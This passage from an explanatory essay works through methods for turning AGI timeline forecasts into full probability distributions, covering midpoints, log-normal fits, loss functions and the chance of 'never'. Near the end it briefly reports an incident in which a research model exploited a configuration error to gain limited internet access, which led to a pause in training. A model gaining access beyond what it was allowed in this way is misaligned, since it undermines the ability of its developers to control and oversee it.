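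The geometric midpoint is the median if the waiting time follows a log-normal curve. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about one forecasting team's AGI estimates, gives a reason to think in ratios, which is that the actual wait seems as likely to be twice a forecaster's estimate as half of it. The commenter was justifying a way to average different people's dates, but the same reasoning is plausible for one person's uncertainty about a long wait, since a ten-year error is large for something expected in 2030 and small for something expected in 2100.

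Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median date as well as 5th and 95th percentile dates, so their answers allow a test. They were asked when a single AI system would first do four things: pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports the medians and ranges below, but not the midpoints, which count from 2022.

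| Group | Range (90%) | Geometric midpoint | Arithmetic midpoint | Median given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2035–2120 | 2058 | 2077 | 2060 |
| All experts | 2029–2097 | 2045 | 2063 | 2046 |

For the superforecasters, the range runs from 13 to 98 years away, so the geometric midpoint is √(13 × 98), or 35.7 years. The geometric midpoint is about two years too early for them and one year too early for the experts, while the arithmetic midpoint is about 17 years too late for both. The calculation must use waiting times rather than calendar years, because √(2035 × 2120) is 2077, the same answer as the arithmetic midpoint.

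This is good evidence for using the geometric midpoint, but it has two limits. The figures describe groups, so the person whose 5th percentile date was 2035 may not be the person whose median was 2060. The result also depends on how much probability falls before the range and how much falls after it. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI may never arrive could put 5% before the range and 20% after it, which would make their median later than the midpoint.

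The choice of midpoint matters most for wide ranges. In the superforecasters' range, the longest wait is more than seven times the shortest, and the two midpoints are almost 20 years apart. For a range of 10 to 15 years, they differ by about three months. Armstrong used the arithmetic midpoint to code public predictions, so his dates for people who gave very wide ranges may be too late.

### A most likely year and an average year

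Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, predicted for a decade that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) specified that 2025 was his mode and 2028 his mean. The probability he gave to the 2030s pulled the mean later, and he wrote that he had not become more pessimistic. Recording his "2025" as a median would therefore have placed the median somewhat too early.

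On 31 December 2011, Legg repeated both figures and described his forecast as log-normal, on the assumption that nothing as disruptive as a nuclear war would happen. That is enough to fix the median. If the logarithm of the waiting time has mean μ and variance σ², the features of a log-normal curve are:

- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Multiplying the mode by the square of the mean cancels σ² and leaves e^(3μ), the cube of the median. So median³ = mode × mean², with all three measured in years from the forecast. At the end of 2011, Legg's mode was 13 years away and his mean was 16. The product 13 × 16² is 3,328, and its cube root is 14.9 years, which puts his median near the start of 2027. Because the mean is squared, the median is about two-thirds of the way from the mode to the mean when the two are close together.

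Legg also stated a median directly, and it is about a year later than the calculated one. In an interview from the same period, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, again assuming no global catastrophe. The geometric midpoint of 2018 and 2050, counted from 2011, is also close, at 2027 or 2028, while the arithmetic midpoint is 2034.

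The agreement does not extend to the later part of the forecast. A log-normal curve with Legg's mode and mean reaches 90% in about 2036, 14 years before the 90% date he gave in the interview. The mode and mean were enough to locate the middle of his forecast but were a poor guide to how late he thought AGI could arrive.

The geometric midpoint does worse than the arithmetic one on Legg's 2009 figures. He gave 2018 to 2036 as a 90% range, which has a geometric midpoint of 2024 and an arithmetic midpoint of 2027. The formula that uses the mode and mean also gives 2027. A median of 2024 would be earlier than his most likely year, which is unusual for a forecast whose mean is later than its mode. When a range comes with other information, the converter should check the midpoint against it.

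The formula works only for a forecaster who gives no probability to "never", and it fails if the mean reflects a small chance of very late arrival that the log-normal curve doesn't capture. Few forecasters now report a mean, and Legg has since stated a median directly. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives even odds that minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, will arrive by 2028. He expects full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, three to six years after that. His median seems not to have changed since the interview if he then used "human-level machine intelligence" to mean minimal AGI, but it has moved several years later if he meant full AGI.

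## Building the full distribution

A median gives only one date, so finding Karnofsky's probability for 2045, or the year in which his probability reaches 25%, requires a curve between his stated points. The simplest way to draw one is to spread the probability for each period evenly over the years in it.

### Bins

Karnofsky's three figures fill three bins, with some probability left over. The table treats his "more than 10%" as exactly 10%. The derived figures here and below are not his.

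| Period | Probability | Points per year | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2036 | 10 points | 0.67 | 0.7% |
| 2036–2060 | 40 points | 1.67 | 2.4% |
| 2060–2100 | 16.7 points | 0.42 | 1.0% |
| After 2100 or never | 33.3 points | – | – |

A bin's probability divided by its length in years gives its percentage points per year. Between 2036 and 2060, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived falls from 90% to 50%, so the yearly chance of arrival, given that it has not already happened, averages 1 − (50/90)^(1/24), or 2.4%.

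The yearly chance therefore more than triples after 2036 and falls by more than half after 2060. Karnofsky would probably accept that general shape, because some of his sources imply a similar one. By the same arithmetic, the biological anchors forecast implies a yearly chance of about 0.7% up to 2036, 3.0% from then to 2055 and 2.0% for the rest of the century. Karnofsky also cites *Human Trajectory*, which extrapolates past economic growth and implies explosive growth by 2043 to 2065. Someone who expects transformative AI around mid-century, and who would start to doubt those models if it didn't arrive then, should assign it a yearly chance that rises and then falls.

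The rise in the yearly chance is less certain than the fall after 2060. If Karnofsky's real figure for 2036 was 23%, his yearly chance would be level at about 1.8% until 2060. The fall doesn't depend on how far above 10% his 2036 figure was. To keep the yearly chance at 2.4% until 2100, he would have had to give about 81% by then instead of two-thirds.

He would surely reject the sudden changes at the bin edges, though. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, the yearly chance climbs to 3.2% in the last year before 2060 and drops to 0.8% in the next. Nothing in his argument singles out 2060, which is just a round date. These jumps have little effect on cumulative probabilities, but they make bins a bad guide to how the chance changes from year to year.

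### Fitting a named curve

A smoother method is to choose a standard family of curves and adjust it until it passes through the stated points. Three families are common for waiting times, and each has two adjustable numbers:

- **Log-normal.** The yearly chance rises and later falls.
- **Gamma.** The yearly chance rises or falls towards a fixed level. Some gamma curves describe the wait for several steps to happen one after another, each at the same constant rate.
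- **Weibull.** The hazard rate is proportional to a power of time, so it keeps rising, keeps falling or stays constant. The constant and rising rules for extending a single window are both Weibull curves, with the power fixed at 0 and 1.

Two adjustable numbers are enough to match two points exactly. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), a paper on converting forecasts from one form to another, gives the formula for a bell curve. For a log-normal, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the waiting times, *t*₁ and *t*₂:

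- σ = (ln *t*₂ − ln *t*₁) / (*z*₂ − *z*₁)
- μ = ln *t*₁ − *z*₁σ

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations from the centre at which a bell curve reaches the stated percentage. It is −1.282 for 10%, 0 for 50% and 0.431 for two-thirds.

Karnofsky's first two dates are 15 and 39 years after he spoke, and the logarithms of those waits are 2.708 and 3.664. The second date is his 50% point, so the centre, μ, is 3.664. The spread, σ, is (3.664 − 2.708) / 1.282, or 0.746. The year 2100 is 79 years after he spoke, and ln 79 is 4.369, which is (4.369 − 3.664) / 0.746, or about 0.95, standard deviations above the centre. The log-normal therefore puts the probability by 2100 at about 83%, compared with the two-thirds Karnofsky gave.

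The table compares this result with the other families, fitted to the same two points, and with two ways of filling the bins.

| Method | By 2045 | Year of 25% | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins, even spread | 25% | 2045 | 67% |
| Bins, constant yearly chance | 28% | 2043 | 67% |
| Log-normal | 26% | 2044 | 83% |
| Gamma | 24% | 2045 | 89% |
| Weibull | 23% | 2045 | 94% |

The choice of method hardly matters between the stated points. Karnofsky's figures allow any probability from 10% to 50% by 2045, but all five methods give between 23% and 28%. Each method assumes that the probability builds up without sudden jumps, so they could all be wrong if he had a particular decade in mind.

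This also makes it possible to compare him with Scott Alexander at the 25% level. Karnofsky reaches it between 2043 and 2045 and Alexander in 2027, a gap of 16 to 18 years, compared with 26 years at the median. (Their milestones differ, so not all of the gap is disagreement.)

The choice of distribution matters a great deal past the last fitted point. The Weibull overshoots most because its yearly chance keeps rising, the gamma overshoots less because its yearly chance levels off, and the log-normal overshoots least because its yearly chance eventually falls. All three climb towards 100%, whereas Karnofsky's own curve may level off well below it.

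Fitting the log-normal to a different pair of points only moves the error to the third. A log-normal through his 2036 and 2100 figures has its median in 2073, 13 years too late. One through his 2060 and 2100 figures gives 28% by 2036. That is consistent with "more than 10%", but someone who believed 28% would be unlikely to describe it that way.

### Alexander's three figures

Alexander's 25%, 50% and 75% dates are 2027, 2034 and 2045. The ends of those years are 1.56, 8.56 and 19.56 years after the Astral Codex Ten post of 11 June 2026.

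A log-normal through the outer two points has its median at their geometric midpoint, √(1.56 × 19.56), or 5.52 years, which falls in December 2031. Alexander's own median is three years later, by which time the curve has reached 59%.

The other two pairs of points do no better:

| Points matched | By end of 2027 | By end of 2034 | By end of 2045 | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's own figures | 25% | 50% | 75% | not given |
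| 2027 and 2045 | 25% | 59% | 75% | 2087 |
| 2027 and 2034 | 25% | 50% | 63% | 2243 |
| 2034 and 2045 | 8% | 50% | 75% | 2067 |

Each of these curves matches two of his three figures, but their 90% dates span 176 years. A reader who saw only one curve and its 90% date would not know about this spread.

If a forecaster's three stated points come from a log-normal, the first pair and the second pair will give the same σ. For Alexander the two values are 2.52 and 1.23, and for Karnofsky they are 0.75 and 1.64. A log-normal fitted to the two earliest points rises too slowly for Alexander and too quickly for Karnofsky, so no standard correction could repair both.

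Bins match all of Alexander's figures, assigning 16 percentage points per year up to the end of 2027, 3.6 per year from 2028 to 2034 and 2.3 per year after that. But they don't peak in 2031, the year AGI arrives in the "modal scenario" he describes in the same Astral Codex Ten post. The 25 points before 2028 are split between the rest of 2026 and 2027, so one of those years holds at least 12.5. For 2031 to be the most likely year, it would also need at least 12.5 points, half of what he gives to the seven years from 2028 to 2034. He could believe that, but it's more likely that he meant a typical story than a modal year, so a converter shouldn't adjust the distribution to peak in 2031.

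We can also infer almost nothing about the far end of the distribution from his 25%, 50% and 75% dates. These dates are the distribution's quartiles, which researchers often use to elicit an expert's beliefs. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) presents an expert whose quartiles are −0.67, 0 and 0.67, and shows that a normal curve, a Student's *t* curve and a Cauchy curve can all fit them. The normal curve puts about 0.1% of its probability above 3, while the Cauchy curve puts about 7% there (these percentages are not from the paper).

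### When the curve misses a point

An analyst can reject a distribution family that doesn't fit a single forecaster's answers, but this is harder with a large survey. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Half of the respondents named years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for set numbers of years, 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI and 10, 20 and 50 for other milestones.

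A gamma curve generally misses at least one of the respondent's three points, so the analyst needs a loss function, a formula that scores how badly a curve fits. The computer then looks for the curve with the lowest score. Earlier analyses of the survey used squared error, which adds up (*p* − *q*)² over the three points, where *p* is the respondent's probability at a given date and *q* is the curve's.

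In a 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski found that a typical fit was acceptable but more than 15% of fits were extremely poor. In the worst of them, the curve matched two points well and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski calculates that this multiplied the odds by 777, from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, using the unrounded probability.

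Squared error lets a fitted curve overshoot a 90% answer because it treats a 10-point gap as equally bad anywhere on the curve. Even if the curve reaches 100%, the penalty is only 0.1², or 0.01. Raising "even odds" to 60% incurs the same penalty, though it is a much smaller change of belief than cutting a one-in-ten chance of failure to one in 5,000.

Adamczewski recommends log loss instead, which adds up the following over the three points:

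−[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

Each term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches 0% or 100%. It exceeds that minimum by 0.02 when the curve gives 60% for a stated 50%, and by 0.53 when the curve gives 99.98% for a stated 90%. Log loss therefore penalizes the second error about 26 times as much as the first, whereas squared error penalizes them equally. When Adamczewski refitted the gamma curves with log loss, the fits accounted for the outer points.

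*A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026), however, describes squared error as standard practice when fitting curves to experts' cumulative probabilities. There is a reasonable case for it, because people don't state probabilities very precisely. The 2008 elicitation paper notes that analysts often expect experts to be accurate only to the nearest 5 points. "90%" might then mean anything from about 85% to 95%, and a loss function that reacts strongly to small differences near 100% could give too much weight to rounding. But even 95% is odds of only 19 to 1, so rounding cannot explain a fit at 7,000 to 1, and Adamczewski's objection holds for 10% and 90% answers.

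An unsuitable family of distributions will fit poorly even with a better loss function. The table shows a log-normal fitted to all three of Karnofsky's points at once.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds | 2060 |
| Log-normal, squared error | 14% | 44% | 70% | 2066 |
| Log-normal, log loss | 13% | 43% | 71% | 2067 |

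The two loss functions give nearly the same curve, and both move his median by six or seven years. He stated that median outright, so the fitted value is less accurate than the one he gave.

### Curves through every point

An obvious remedy is a family of distributions with a third parameter. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), a paper on combining experts' judgements, uses the shifted log-logistic, which can skew in either direction and match a low, a middle and a high estimate. The third parameter moves the date at which the curve starts.

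This family can pass through all three of Karnofsky's points, but only if the curve starts almost 14 years after he spoke. That curve gives transformative AI no chance before late 2034 and then puts the whole 10% into about 15 months. The curve that fits Alexander's forecast has to start in 2015, and it puts 19% of the probability before the day he published it. Each curve matches everything the forecaster said but implies something he plainly doesn't believe, so anyone converting a forecast should always check what the curve implies outside the stated dates.

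Adamczewski writes that he knows of no standard three-parameter family that can match every set of three points. His reanalysis uses flexible curves of his own design, which do match every point. They keep a simple, smooth shape and can have a lower limit, such as the date of the survey. Their mathematics is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves. A similar result is possible without his software by joining the points with straight lines or a smooth curve that never falls, then choosing a separate curve for each end, as *Foundation Model Forecasts* describes.

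In a later survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience. They first tried fitting a metalog, a family of distributions that can take many shapes, and accepted the fit only if it came within one year of every date the respondent gave. If the metalog failed this test, they tried up to three other families in a fixed order.

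The metalog fitted the answers of 812 respondents (66.4%), and the other families fitted 302 more. No family fitted the remaining 109 (8.9%), so Dreksler and colleagues left them out of the analyses that used curves. This procedure follows people's answers far more closely than a single gamma family does. However, two people with similar answers can end up with differently shaped curves between their points, and the excluded respondents may not be a random sample, because unusual answers are presumably the hardest to fit.

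These refinements made almost no difference to the combined forecast from the 2023 survey. Adamczewski found that changing the loss function hardly moved the pooled curve, and that switching from gamma to flexible curves had barely more effect. Using the Weibull or a generalised gamma distribution also changed little. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, but suggests it may be because most of the original fits were acceptable.

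The HLMI forecast averages the curves of 1,714 people, so a 10-point error in one person's curve moves the average by less than 0.01 points. Even if 15% of the curves were 10 points too high at the same date, the average would rise by only 1.5 points. In practice the errors fall at different dates and probably in both directions, which means many of them cancel.

None of this protects a forecast from one person, because the result is a single curve. Karnofsky's own estimate is a one-in-three chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by 2100. A log-normal curve through his first two points lowers that to about one in six, and a Weibull curve lowers it to one in 16. Someone planning for a century without transformative AI would reach quite different conclusions from these three numbers.

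### Choosing a method

The right method depends on where the wanted date lies and on what the forecaster has said about the shape.

- **Interpolate** when the date lies between two stated points. Try both an even spread and a constant yearly chance, and report both answers if they differ by enough to matter. For Karnofsky in 2045 they give 25% and 28%, so "about a quarter" is a fair summary. Bins are good enough for this purpose, and they have the advantage that any reader can check them.
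- **Fit a curve** when the forecaster has named a family, as Shane Legg did with the log-normal, or when a survey needs one curve per person. Prefer a curve that passes through every stated point. If the software offers only two-number families, use log loss, print the fitted probabilities beside the stated ones, and discard any fit that moves a stated median by more than the forecaster's own rounding would allow. Even a named family needs checking, since Legg's log-normal did not match the 90% date he gave elsewhere.
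- **Stop at the stated points** when the date lies beyond the last of them and the forecaster has given no reason to prefer one shape. A log-normal through Karnofsky's first two points reaches 90% in 2122 and a Weibull in 2092, but the second date contradicts his figure for 2100 and the first has no support in anything he wrote. The honest entry for his 90% date is "after 2100, if at all". The same applies to his mean, which depends on the whole of the missing tail.

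If the forecaster is available, asking one more question helps more than any of these methods. Asking Alexander for his probability by 2070 would distinguish between the curves that reach 90% in 2067, 2087 and 2243, which fitting to his existing figures cannot do.

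## The probability left over: later, never, or conditional

Karnofsky's "two-thirds by 2100" leaves a one-third probability that transformative AI arrives later or never, and he did not say how to divide it between the two. The split does not affect his median, but it does affect his 75% date and his mean.

### Two ways to complete Karnofsky's forecast

One option is to assume that the yearly chance of about 1% between 2060 and 2100 continues after 2100. The chance of no arrival falls from one half to one third over those 40 years, so at the same rate it falls to one quarter after another 40 × ln(4/3) / ln(3/2), or about 28 years. The cumulative probability of arrival then reaches 75% in about 2128 and 90% in about 2219, and the probability that transformative AI never arrives is zero.

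The other option is to give "never" a share of its own. Suppose that transformative AI never arrives with probability *q*, and that otherwise the waiting time follows a log-normal curve. The cumulative probability after *t* years is then

(1 − *q*) × Φ((ln *t* − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. This curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can match all three of Karnofsky's points. It does so when *q* is about 31%. Dividing his 10%, 50% and 66.7% by 0.69 gives 14.5%, 72.5% and 96.6%, which a bell curve reaches at −1.06, 0.60 and 1.83 standard deviations. The steps between those values are 1.66 and 1.23. The steps between the logarithms of his waiting times are 0.956 and 0.706. The ratio is about 1.74 both times, so one curve passes through all three points.

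| | Yearly chance continues | Log-normal with "never" |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036, 2060 and 2100 | 10%, 50%, 67% | 10%, 50%, 67% |
| Arrival after 2100 | 33% | about 2% |
| Never | 0% | about 31% |
| 75% date | about 2128 | none |
| Median, if it ever arrives | 2060 | about 2049 |
| Mean | about 2101 | infinite |

Both columns are consistent with everything Karnofsky said, but he stated neither of them. The 31% follows from the assumed shape of the curve and isn't evidence of what he believes. Other standard curves give similar figures (about 30% for a log-logistic and 33% for a Weibull) only because they also have a single hump, which must be nearly over by 2100 to match his first two points. Nearly all the remaining probability must then be assigned to "never".

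Splits between these two are just as consistent with his words. Suppose half of the last third, or 16.7 points, is "never". The probability of arrival after a given year would then fall from 33.3 points in 2060 to 16.7 in 2100, halving in 40 years. If it halves again by 2140, the cumulative probability of arrival reaches 75% that year. The same method gives the other dates below.

| Probability of never | 75% date |
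|---|---|
| 0% | 2128 |
| 10% | 2133 |
| 16.7% | 2140 |
| 20% | 2148 |
| 24% | 2187 |
| 25% or more | none |

Raising the probability that transformative AI never arrives from zero to about 20% delays Karnofsky's 75% date by only two decades. As that probability rises from 20% to 25%, the date gets later without limit. Anyone giving a 75% date for Karnofsky should therefore say that it assumes this probability is below about 20%.

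### When a median or mean exists

A percentile date exists only if the total probability of arrival, over all time, reaches that percentage. For the median, the total must reach 50%. Karnofsky's forecast reaches 50% before 2100, but the semi-informative forecast he lists beside it reaches only 20% by then. If that forecast's average yearly chance between 2060 and 2100 continued, its median would fall in about 2324. If more than half of its probability is on "never", it has no median. A reader cannot tell which is the case from the figures up to 2100 alone.

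The mean is more sensitive than the median to a chance of "never", which counts as an infinitely long wait. Even a 1% chance makes the average wait infinite. Forecasters who report a mean anyway are probably averaging only over the futures in which AI arrives. For the log-normal completion above, that average is about 2054, compared with a median of 2060 for the whole forecast. If a forecaster allows for "never", any mean should be accompanied by a note on which futures it covers.

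### Why forecasters leave some probability over

In an Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander puts 25% on AGI arriving after 2045, mostly because of his own possible errors and biases. He allows for being "fundamentally wrong about everything" and admits to overapplying the rule of thumb that "Nothing Ever Happens". He also wants to leave room for the outside view, since some smart people, such as the AI as a Normal Technology team, seem to think very late dates possible.

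He gives the specific obstacles elsewhere in his post, as arguments for a later date in general. AI progress might stall near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. AI might need a kind of continuous learning that written notes can't replace. A worldwide shortage of computing power, which he expects in about 2028, might slow progress more than he thinks. A model of AI progress could include all three obstacles, but not the chance that the model itself is wrong. Much of his last 25% is an allowance for that chance, which is a good reason not to calculate it by extending a curve from his earlier dates.

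Alexander calls these arguments for "very late dates" and does not mention "never". His timelines assume no catastrophe and no international pause, which rules out two of the most obvious ways AGI might never arrive. Most of his 25% is therefore probably for late arrival, though he allows for being wrong about everything, which could include whether AGI is possible.

### The "never" box

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey that let respondents choose "never". They approached 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 responded. The respondents came from two sets of conferences, a Greek association of AI researchers, and a list of the 100 most cited authors in the field. The survey defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, an easier milestone than the HLMI of the AI Impacts surveys.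 Müller and Bostrom asked by what year respondents would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing. For each, respondents could choose a year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never".

| Probability asked about | Ticked "never" | Least probability of never this implies | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | 90% | 2022 | 2036 |
| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | 50% | 2040 | 2081 |
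| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | 10% | 2075 | 2183 |

The third column follows from the survey question but does not appear in the survey. Someone who ticks "never" at 90% thinks the probability that HLMI has arrived will never reach 90%, which leaves at least 10% for no arrival (or arrival after 5000, the last year listed). That is different from thinking HLMI is impossible, so it would be a mistake to report that 16.5% of the experts thought HLMI would never exist.

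The three counts also put limits on the group's average probability of "never". If all 170 people answered each part, and anyone who ticked the box at a lower percentage also ticked it at the higher ones, then 2 people gave "never" at least 90%, 5 gave it between 50% and 90%, 21 gave it between 10% and 50%, and the other 142 gave it at most 10%. The average is therefore at least (2 × 90 + 5 × 50 + 21 × 10) / 170, or about 4%, using the bottom of each band, and at most (2 × 100 + 5 × 90 + 21 × 50 + 142 × 10) / 170, or about 18%, using the top.

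Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" answers from both the medians and the means. A single "never" would have made a mean infinite. The means still depend heavily on the last year respondents could pick. If one person had picked 5000 instead of 2081 at the 50% level, the mean would have risen by about 18 years.

For the medians, it would have been better to keep the "never" answers and count them as later than any named year. This makes little difference at the 50% level, where the median moves from the middle of the 163 named years to about 52% of the way through them. At the 90% level, it moves from the middle of the 142 named years to about 60% of the way through. The paper's summary gives a 90% chance by 2075, but the median for all 170 respondents can't be earlier than that and is probably later.

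Another of the survey's questions suggests that the "never" box is only a rough measure of respondents' views. When asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only two people ticked "never" for the 10% probability, though anyone who meant the other answer literally should have done so.

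The people most inclined to tick "never" may also have skipped the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

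How many people choose "never" also depends on the milestone. At AI@50, a 2006 conference, participants voted on the earliest date machines could simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence", and 50 out of 123 (41%) chose "never". Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, covers an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 3.9% thought AGI could not be achieved. Opinion has probably shifted, but the wording differs too much to measure the shift from these figures.

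Each of these polls also counts people instead of averaging their probabilities. The results would be the same whether the researchers who didn't call AGI unachievable each gave "never" a 0% or a 20% chance.

At the other extreme, surveys that fit standard curves assign zero probability to "never". Grace and colleagues built their forecasts from gamma curves, which always rise to 100%. The zero comes from the choice of curve, and their respondents may have thought otherwise.

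### When the forecast assumes arrival

Some forecasters avoid the problem by asking two questions, one about whether the milestone will arrive by a distant date and one about when, if it does. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports such a pair from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

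- It outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The 2050 median is therefore conditional and excludes the 20% probability that the panel does not agree before 2100.

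To include them, multiply each conditional probability by 80%:

| Date | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the date at which the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway from 50% to 75%, so with an even spread it falls halfway between 2050 and 2065, in about 2057. A constant yearly chance over those 15 years also gives about 2057. (The multiplication and both medians are not the institute's.)

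If the condition has probability *c*, the overall median is the conditional percentile 0.5/*c*. That is roughly the 56th percentile when *c* is 90%, the 71st when it is 70% and the 83rd when it is 60%. When *c* is below 50%, there is no median within the period. The same rule applies to other percentiles, so the panel's overall 25% date is its conditional 31st percentile, in about 2042.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" in its heading and states the condition only in the text below. A reader who relies on the heading will think the experts gave a 50% chance by 2050, but on the figures above they gave about 40%. The superforecasters also gave an 80% probability, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall median is later than that too.

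The panel's median of 2050 is conditional on transformative AI arriving this century, while Karnofsky's median of 2060 is not. With the same condition, his median would be the date at which his overall probability reaches 33.3%, half of the two-thirds he gives for arrival by 2100. If his 40 percentage points between 2036 and 2060 are spread evenly, that date is 2050, the same as the panel's. Without the condition, his median is 2060 and the panel's is about 2057. The two medians therefore differ by at most about three years when compared on the same basis, rather than ten, although the milestones differ.

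Multiplying the panel's figures has a weakness: the 80% and the conditional dates are medians of separate questions, and the median panelist on one may not be the median panelist on the other. For example, three panelists might give AGI before 2100 a 30%, 80% and 95% chance, and their conditional chances by 2050 might be 10%, 50% and 90%, in some order. Multiplying the medians gives 80% × 50%, or 40%.

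- If the most confident panelist also expects AGI soonest, and the least confident expects it latest, their overall chances by 2050 are 3%, 40% and 85.5%. The median is 40%, as calculated.
- If the 30% panelist gives 90%, the 80% panelist gives 10% and the 95% panelist gives 50%, the overall chances are 27%, 8% and 47.5%. The median is 27%.

The first pattern seems more natural, since someone more confident that AGI will arrive this century should usually expect it sooner. The calculated 2057 is therefore a reasonable estimate, but only the individual answers could confirm it. The panelists differ enough for it to matter which pattern holds. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the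 other half.

Unlike Karnofsky's third, the leftover 20% also includes the possibility that AGI exists before 2100 but most panelists deny that it meets the definition. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the panel, raises a stronger objection to another of the panel's questions, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios in December 2030. Someone 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose the slow scenario and someone 99% sure of it would both answer "30%", so the answers are not probabilities. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority, but the answer is still a forecast of a vote. Treating it as a forecast of AGI assumes that the panel will judge correctly and promptly.

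### When the forecast assumes an undisturbed world

Other conditions concern the world in which AI develops. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the AI Impacts surveys use nearly the same wording for HLMI. A world war would break that assumption. A pause limited to AI might not, since most science would continue, and respondents may have interpreted the assumption either way. Alexander excludes both a world war and an AI pause.

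The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts use the strictest condition, that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government limit on training or a company's decision to wait would violate this condition. The project had not previously settled which condition to use, and some of its forecasters assumed that nothing would slow progress while its documentation implied the opposite. Small changes between its earlier medians and the August ones may therefore come partly from the condition.

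To remove a condition of this kind, mix two curves:

overall probability by a date = (1 − *s*) × probability without a slowdown + *s* × probability with one

Here *s* is the chance of a slowdown. If a slowdown would rule out arrival altogether, the second term is zero and the rule for the panel's forecast applies, with *c* = 1 − *s*.

Grace and colleagues think it conceivable that expected disruption, which only the HLMI question excluded, explains the gap between HLMI and FAOL in the 2023 survey. The formula can also test this. The pooled HLMI forecast reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it would be about 30% in 2037 if the probability were spread evenly between those years. The FAOL forecast reached only 10% in 2037. For disruption alone to reduce 30% to 10%, *s* would have to be two-thirds. Few AI researchers can have put the chance of something crippling science by 2037 that high,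 so disruption can explain only a small part of the gap.

For most slowdowns, the second curve should show a delay, not a complete stop. The table applies this to Alexander's forecast, assuming that the slowdown delays every date by the same number of years. It uses straight lines between his three points and takes each date as the end of the year. Without a slowdown, his median is the end of 2034.

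| Chance of a slowdown | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay | AGI never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2036 | 2037 | 2040 |
| 40% | 2037 | 2040 | after 2045 |

None of these dates is Alexander's. His 40% chance of a US–China pause should not be put directly in the second row, because it covers any pause agreed before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. He thinks there is an even chance that this point comes ten years or more after AGI, so many of those pauses could start too late to delay AGI. The first row is probably closer to his view.

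The table also shows that the length of a slowdown matters as much as its probability. A 40% chance of a five-year delay moves the median by less than three years, while a 20% chance of a permanent stop moves it by more than five.

Events in 2026 showed that these conditions can fail in practice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October. A pause of less than a month at one company has almost no direct effect on a median. But during the pause, a leading developer was moving more slowly than was technically feasible, so a forecast that assumes maximum speed already differs slightly from what happened.

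The cause of a pause matters more than its length. If more capable models cause more serious incidents, slowdowns will become more likely as AGI gets closer, in the same years to which a forecast conditional on full speed assigns much of its probability. Anyone converting the forecast should then use a higher *s* for the years around the median than the short pauses so far suggest. No one has a reliable figure for *s*, so it is better to show the median for two or three values than to build a single value into the forecast.

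## Updating a window as years pass without arrival

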